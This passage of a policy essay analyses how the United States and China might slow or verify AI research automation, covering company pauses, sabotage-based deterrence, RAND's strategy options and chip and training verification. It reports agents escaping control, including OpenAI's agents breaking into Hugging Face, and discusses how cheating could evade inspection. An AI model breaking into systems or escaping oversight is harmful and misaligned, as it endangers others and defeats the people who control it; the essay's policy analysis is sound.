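The gain would be larger if Chinese developers also slowed because they had fewer American methods to copy. If their pace fell to five sixths of its present level, they would catch up after 54 months, and the slowdown would have gained 18 months.

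Amodei also wants to hold China back directly. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). His November essay adds limits on China's remote access to data centers, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

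These measures make it hard for Beijing to see the plan as a safety proposal. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

Critics in the West object that pursuing a large lead could itself drive the race. Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could make China believe it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to general AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that it will obey whichever state owns it.

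*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes an earlier version of Amodei's argument, objecting that "authoritarian" describes how a country governs its own people and doesn't show that it threatens other countries. That is a fair point about the word, though China could still threaten others for reasons unrelated to its form of government.

The objection that the plan drives the race applies more to widening the American lead than to using that lead to slow down. If American companies slowed down, China would have less reason to hurry. But China can see an export ban as soon as it begins, and can't easily see that an American company has slowed its training. The plan may therefore look much more hostile from Beijing than from San Francisco.

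### Building AI for defense

Competition also gives developers a security argument for going faster. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects people to need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time. He sees a narrow window for using the best available models to make critical systems more secure. But he writes that the need for defense must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

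Kahn considers the argument for speed circular, because its remedy for dangerous AI is more powerful AI. Developers can give defenders an advantage over most attackers without faster training by releasing a new model to them some months before anyone else. This helps less against a state that trains its own models, and the argument for speed is strongest when the rival is such a state. Even then, a stronger model is useful for defense only if its owner can control it.

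Pachocki also says that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement (RSI) because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he stresses that he doesn't mean a great acceleration is the right choice for the research community as a whole, especially in the short term. This is close to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. He proposes turning the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into mandatory conditions for further development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

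### What companies gave up in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down somewhat in 2026, though no law required it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the break-in at Hugging Face. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Six days later, OpenAI began to release Astra. In late September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause in training OpenAI's latest models. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

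Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. The company says no incident prompted the delay and that it will extend the delay if its progress on security and alignment isn't good enough. It has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety-related work and that more than 100 others will follow.

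These decisions show that a company can pause during a race, at least for a few weeks. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, six weeks would use up nearly half of that lead. The same delay is only about an eighth to a quarter of Anthropic's 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. American competitors therefore probably put a tighter limit on how long Anthropic can wait than Chinese ones do. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

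The argument that the United States cannot pause because of China is weaker in one respect, because an American law could make all the country's AI companies wait at the same time. The country would give up some of its lead over China, but no company would have to fear losing ground to another, which is probably the larger obstacle to a pause.

The evidence from 2026 has serious limits. OpenAI paused after accidents, so its pauses are weak evidence of whether it would stop because of a forecast. Both companies chose what to stop and when to resume, and older models could keep working on new research in the meantime. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The financial cost may also have been small. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, although other news may have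 contributed.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Many people inside the companies also want more than voluntary pauses. IFP reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated research through international coordination.

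### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A government that doesn't expect its rival to slow down might threaten to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, calls deterrence through such threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would first respond with covert cyberattacks, and might strike data centers if those failed. States that expected this response would not seek that control.

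The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither nuclear power would attack because the other could destroy it in return. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but a state would have to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, and so would have to act on a forecast.

The threat can prevent a race only if states can detect a rival's bid. A new data center is visible from space, but a company could move from AI that assists its researchers to AI that replaces them without changing its building or chips. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the company's speedup, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

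False alarms would be common even if the intelligence were good. Suppose one large AI program in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency flags 90% of the real bids and 10% of the other programs. Out of 1,000 programs, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 others, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

States also need to know what would provoke an attack. Recursive self-improvement has no obvious line, because companies' own thresholds range from a twofold to a fivefold acceleration. If the line were "fully autonomous" research, a developer could get around it by having a human nominally approve the work. A lower line, such as AI designing most experiments, would be easier to define, but a company might cross it during normal business.

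Finally, the state that commits the sabotage has to hold back afterwards. If it continued its own project, sabotage would just be a way to win, and the other state would have good reason to retaliate or rebuild in secret. RSI makes restraint harder because even a six-month delay can grow into a large gap in capability if r is above 1. An attack would damage machines but not erase what researchers had learned, so the threat of sabotage would have to continue for as long as the rival could rebuild.

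Several RAND researchers have criticized the scheme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of attack isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence probably wouldn't be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The threat might also encourage states to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it.

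*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers the first criticism, since the sabotage it describes starts with covert cyberattacks, which might need to disrupt only a few critical systems. But covert sabotage is a poor warning, because if a training run fails and its owner blames a software bug, the attack has delayed the project without deterring the next attempt. An unclear line for what would trigger sabotage could make a cautious government stay well away from it, but it could also lead a nervous government to attack a program that its owner considered ordinary research.

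AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a way to make such a threat more stable. In its scenario, states deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", all AI research is public, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Public research would make a secret bid easier to notice and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so none would be far ahead. But it would also give every state the methods it needed if the arrangement broke down.

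In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put less weight on stopping the rival. They recommend a more resilient AI industry and better means of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever the pace of progress. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they warn that the idea of a winner-takes-all race can make states behave unpredictably, because those states are acting on fears about the future. A country that expects to survive coming second in the race has less reason to attack, but resilience would not protect it from a system that nobody could control.

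### Research behind closed doors

A government that fears theft and sabotage has reasons to close off research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a Commerce Department order for Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, on undefined national security grounds. A strict reading of the order would exclude Britain's testers and many of the company's own researchers. The article also cites a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. Neither the order nor the engineers' work there amounts to a government takeover of AI research.

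A fully classified program would escape most of the rules discussed so far. California and New York can't directly regulate a federal agency, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Outside evaluators would need security clearances and couldn't publish much of what they found. Other countries would know less about the program, so they would be more likely to assume the worst.

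State control would have some advantages for safety. A government could protect models from spies better than most companies can, and it could order every team to stop at once. Secret programs can also have overseers, such as congressional intelligence committees and inspectors general. But these overseers would be few, and they would depend heavily on information from officials whose main task was to stay ahead of China.

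A government that wants to win the race also has a reason not to interfere with AI companies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal notes that private laboratories have the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge about their weaknesses. He warns that political interference would slow innovation and reduce foreign trust in American technology. An arrangement in which companies do the research and the government restricts who may see it therefore seems more likely than a new Manhattan Project. This could still keep the most important evidence about recursive self-improvement from the public.

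### RAND's case for keeping options open

In September 2026, RAND published a strategy called "Freedom of Action". Its main idea is that nobody knows which approach to superintelligence is best, so the United States should spend money now to keep several possible. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarizes the seven approaches RAND compares.

| Approach | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
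| Dominance | Lead development and suppress other programs |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China |
| Preparedness | Rely on informal coordination, testing and the ability to recover from incidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programs |
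| Continuity of society | Build protected settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid development to produce safety |

Under the deterrence approach, unlike in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States would stop its own frontier development first. This would make its promise of restraint more believable, but the United States would also give up its lead while depending on its ability to find and stop everyone else's programs.

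The best approach depends on five questions that RAND asks: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous, whether people and AI can coexist stably, whether states can agree to restrain themselves, whether one state can gain a decisive advantage, and whether states can suppress one another's programs. Evidence about RSI bears most directly on the first question. If METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic is an early sign of sustained acceleration, the danger may be close, and RAND's reasoning would favor approaches that gain time and build defenses.

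For now, RAND recommends work that would help under several of these approaches, such as safety research, government expertise, emergency plans and tools to verify agreements. It also wants the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, including the compute behind it. Much of this resembles the low-delay duties at the top of the first table. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the outcome, thinks current American policy mostly resembles the acceleration approach, and he compares that policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

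The strategy is easier to defend while progress is slow enough to leave time for a choice. If AI research started to accelerate sharply, the United States might have to choose between a halt and a race within months, before verification tools were ready. Some preparations would also look hostile to other countries. A large reserve of compute could keep both dominance and co-development possible, but Beijing would have little way of knowing which one Washington intended.

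## Whether rival states could agree on limits and verify them

The United States and China would both find it easier to hold back if each could check that the other was doing the same. How hard it would be to check depends on what they agreed to limit. They could limit fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI), the pace of automated research, the compute used for it, or only the secrecy around it. The rules in the table are invented examples.

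| Limit on | Example of a rule | What inspectors would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | States report their large data centers and how much research AI directs | Whether the reports are true and complete |
| Compute | AI-designed experiments get at most a fifth of a developer's chips | How many chips there are and what each is doing |
| Pace | At least 90 days pass between one model and the next | When training began, and whether small updates added up to a new model |
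| Autonomy | No system trains a successor without human approval | Whether the approver understood the plan and could have refused it |

The rule against secrecy is the easiest to start with, because a government that files no reports or turns inspectors away breaks it openly. But checking that the reports are complete takes much the same work as enforcing a limit on compute. Among rules that would restrict research, a cap on the size of a training run is probably the easiest to check, since the largest runs occupy thousands of chips for months. A cap on compute for automated research also requires inspectors to know what the chips are doing. A limit on autonomy is the hardest to check, because a nominal approval leaves the same record as a real one.

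### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), sets out a detailed plan for verification. Governments would first confidentially declare their large clusters of AI chips and what they use them for. A verifier would then check whether developers did the work they declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared clusters were used for anything else, and whether any clusters were left undeclared.

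A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centers, the state will hide a data center, and the whole system will have a 30% chance of catching it.

Governments can already find data centers by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, satellite images and spying. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them, but this will get harder as China develops its own chip industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Existing chips are also a problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial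 Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because each country would assume that the other was hiding some.

Finding a data center shows how much automated research a country could run, but not whether it runs any. It may not show whose research it is either, since Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice in November.

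Small clusters are a bigger gap. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, would let nobody keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10^15 useful operations a second, they need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would allow for any training run. But if software efficiency triples every year, then two years later fewer than two chips could get the same result in the same time. If AI made software efficiency improve twice as fast, a fifth of one chip would be enough.

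Testing a new idea can take even less computing power. The Claude agents, for example, improved small models with half-hour training runs on one chip. An agent could find a better training method this way without coming near any threshold, though it might need a large run to show that the method works at full scale. Baker and colleagues leave such small-scale work out of their plan, partly because checking it could mean monitoring consumer hardware.

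### Checking what the chips do

Suppose a developer declares that a cluster spent March training a particular model. The developer sends the code, the data and saved intermediate versions of the model to a small computing center that both governments have secured. Software there repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved versions. Power meters at the original cluster show whether the declared training accounts for all the work the chips did. The center reports only whether the developer passed, so the other country doesn't get the model.

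Devices that intercept the data passing between chips could provide a separate check. The chips could also log what they run and digitally sign the logs to make them hard to forge.

These methods are better suited to training than to the work of research agents. When an agent designs an experiment, the chips are running a finished model, just as they do when it answers customers' questions. To tell these uses apart, a verifier would need samples of what the agents read and wrote. If 1% of a cluster's sessions are secret research, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But sampling works only if the reviewing software recognizes the research and the developer hasn't altered the records. Small projects could also go unnoticed because of measurement error. If power meters were accurate to within 2%, a site with 100,000 chips could have 2,000 doing undeclared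 work.

Part of this technology exists. Chip designers including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced forms of Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other that data. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. However, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could hack current versions. Engineers still have to find or design suitable sensors and network devices, and nobody has tested a complete system against a state that wants to cheat.

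Until better verification technology exists, governments could rely more on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centers can often replace the missing technology. But an inspector with that much access might learn secrets that the technology would have protected.

### Inspectors and informants

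Someone inside a laboratory can find out who chose an experiment and whether the person who approved it understood it. METR's study of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn this way, but Anthropic had invited them. Neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the same access. Formal interviews with researchers would be easier to arrange and would need no new technology, but they would work only if the researchers couldn't lie convincingly.

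Under a protected reporting program, employees could also tell the verifier about a hidden project in confidence, without publishing company secrets. Baker and colleagues consider such programs relatively simple and ready to use, but unproven, because they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Employees would also need protection from a government that wanted to keep the project hidden.

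Automation makes whistleblowing less effective at exposing secret projects. Suppose that each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 98%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is 18%. Interviews also become less effective when fewer people know, so the methods that are ready now would work worst on research that is close to fully autonomous.

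Scher and colleagues propose restricting medium-sized training runs to an approved list of methods, a check that doesn't depend on anyone disclosing forbidden research. If inspectors found an unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs, they would have evidence that somebody had done such research. This would expose a state that used its discoveries in monitored runs, but not one that saved them until it left the agreement.

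### The nuclear comparison

The plan by Baker and colleagues is based on a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons. In both, states make declarations and inspectors check that the declarations are correct and complete. A state that refuses to cooperate arouses suspicion even if inspectors have found nothing. The IAEA also leaves punishment to governments, mainly by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council.

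Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, mainly because AI models, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied over a network. The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability also falls by two thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Nuclear inspectors have also had decades to improve their methods, whereas governments have paid serious attention to frontier AI only since about 2023.

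The IAEA is also a poor precedent because an agreement on RSI would have to restrain the two leading countries themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that the agency began to police civilian nuclear energy in 1957, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept building up their arsenals. The arms control agreements under which Americans and Soviets checked each other directly are a closer model. They show that rivals can accept some exposure, since the two sides even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

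### Proposals for an agreement

MIRI's draft is the most complete proposal and the most restrictive. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and required approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train another on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The coalition would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project. The agreement might last for decades, until researchers knew how to keep superintelligence under control.

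The draft also bans research that advances AI toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a limit on compute alone would fail as algorithms improved, and that a single discovery could undermine it without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

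The draft's biggest weakness is that it may already be late. Scher and colleagues meant it to take effect before AI could automate AI research. They acknowledge that after that, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. By Anthropic's count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, so an agreement signed now would probably need some of those controls.

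Scher and colleagues start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book argues "far less fully" than it does for the danger for two further claims that a decision to stop requires: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that states must enact it now.

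Representative Ro Khanna wants a narrower treaty. In September he called for an "enforceable and verifiable" ban on RSI by the United States and China, with monitoring of frontier laboratories, according to the news agency IANS. A working group of American and Chinese technologists would develop common safeguards. The ban would cover AI that trains itself and is no longer trained by people, which Khanna says doesn't exist yet. Banning something nobody has would burden companies less than MIRI's halt. But inspectors would have to determine whether people are still really in charge, which is the hardest thing to verify, and Khanna hasn't explained how they would do it.

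"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from employees of frontier developers, asks for less than either treaty. It asks only that the US government build the capacity to pace automated research together with other countries. Governments could start building that capacity without first agreeing on how dangerous RSI is, for example by funding better sensors or testing verification at a few volunteer data centers. The signatures also suggest that many people who understand the research would cooperate with inspectors, at least in the United States.

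In the same month, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum where government representatives and independent technical experts would set standards and assess capabilities and risks. He cites the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models, and says the forum could protect companies from commercial pressure to race unsafely. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of what happens in a data center. Analysts writing for Brookings want the G7 countries to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable.

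Verification could also give China a reason to take part. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how a buyer uses exported chips, it might no longer need to ban sales to whole countries. China could then get more chips in return for letting inspectors monitor them. But China might still refuse to depend on American chips with monitoring built in.

### Objections to a ban

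One objection is that no ban could hold for long. Baker and colleagues, who favor work on verification, think it is probably impossible to keep any fixed level of AI capability out of reach indefinitely, because chips become more plentiful and algorithms more efficient. They think verification can give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. This supports an agreement lasting years more than one lasting decades. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to give governments more time, but it is also the part of the proposal that would be hardest for inspectors to enforce.

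Critics could also object that a government that tracks chips, monitors training and watches researchers to enforce an agreement could use the same powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider having no agreement worse, because one to ten people might then end up controlling superintelligence.

The other main objection, which Beijing raised in response to Amodei's plan, is that a limit on AI would protect whoever is ahead. China's foreign ministry also said in September that no single country or company could develop effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). That position leaves little room for a US-led forum.

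China raises a similar objection to nuclear arms control. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) includes the argument that three-way talks with the United States and Russia would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. A country with fewer advanced chips could object in the same way to a treaty that froze each country's compute at its present level.

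Trump is suspicious of restraint for the opposite reason. After the September summit he told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Both countries could reasonably see a halt as a loss, because China would have to stop while behind and the United States would give up its chance to get further ahead.

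Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown or a "grand international agreement" is the right way to approach China. She told CBS News that the United States and China could start by sharing good practice in cybersecurity, cooperating to keep AI away from terrorists, and holding low-level talks on technical details. These steps would not limit recursive self-improvement, but officials who had worked together on smaller problems would find it easier to negotiate inspections.

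### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China said the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House didn't confirm this. The governments had held a first dialogue by September 24, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). That day, during Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and claimed that China felt the same (Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

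The summit still produced two agreements, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The first is a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. The second is a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the name Trump prefers for AI in general. China's one-page statement also mentioned a mechanism for incidents and a dialogue in November. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to "open it up" to China while America was ahead, which seems to rule out inspections.

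The channel could be useful if agents escaped control. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could use it to explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom reports that the governments hadn't specified which incidents it would cover or what information they would share.

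Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had issued its new restrictions on remote access to chips, which China opposed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said that people had to watch the technology carefully, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

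The next day, however, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

China's record of the meeting is much more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that the Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but reports no major breakthrough. The two versions are compatible,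 since "coordination" could include guardrails, but the Chinese version contains no commitment that an inspector could check. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

Bessent described a more specific understanding, that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included it. Even a written version would limit how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it. A laboratory could let a model train its successor without human direction and still comply.

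The reported terms of these agreements don't limit automated research or provide for inspections. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A modest next step would be to agree on a definition of an incident that includes any case where a developer loses control of an agent that does AI research.
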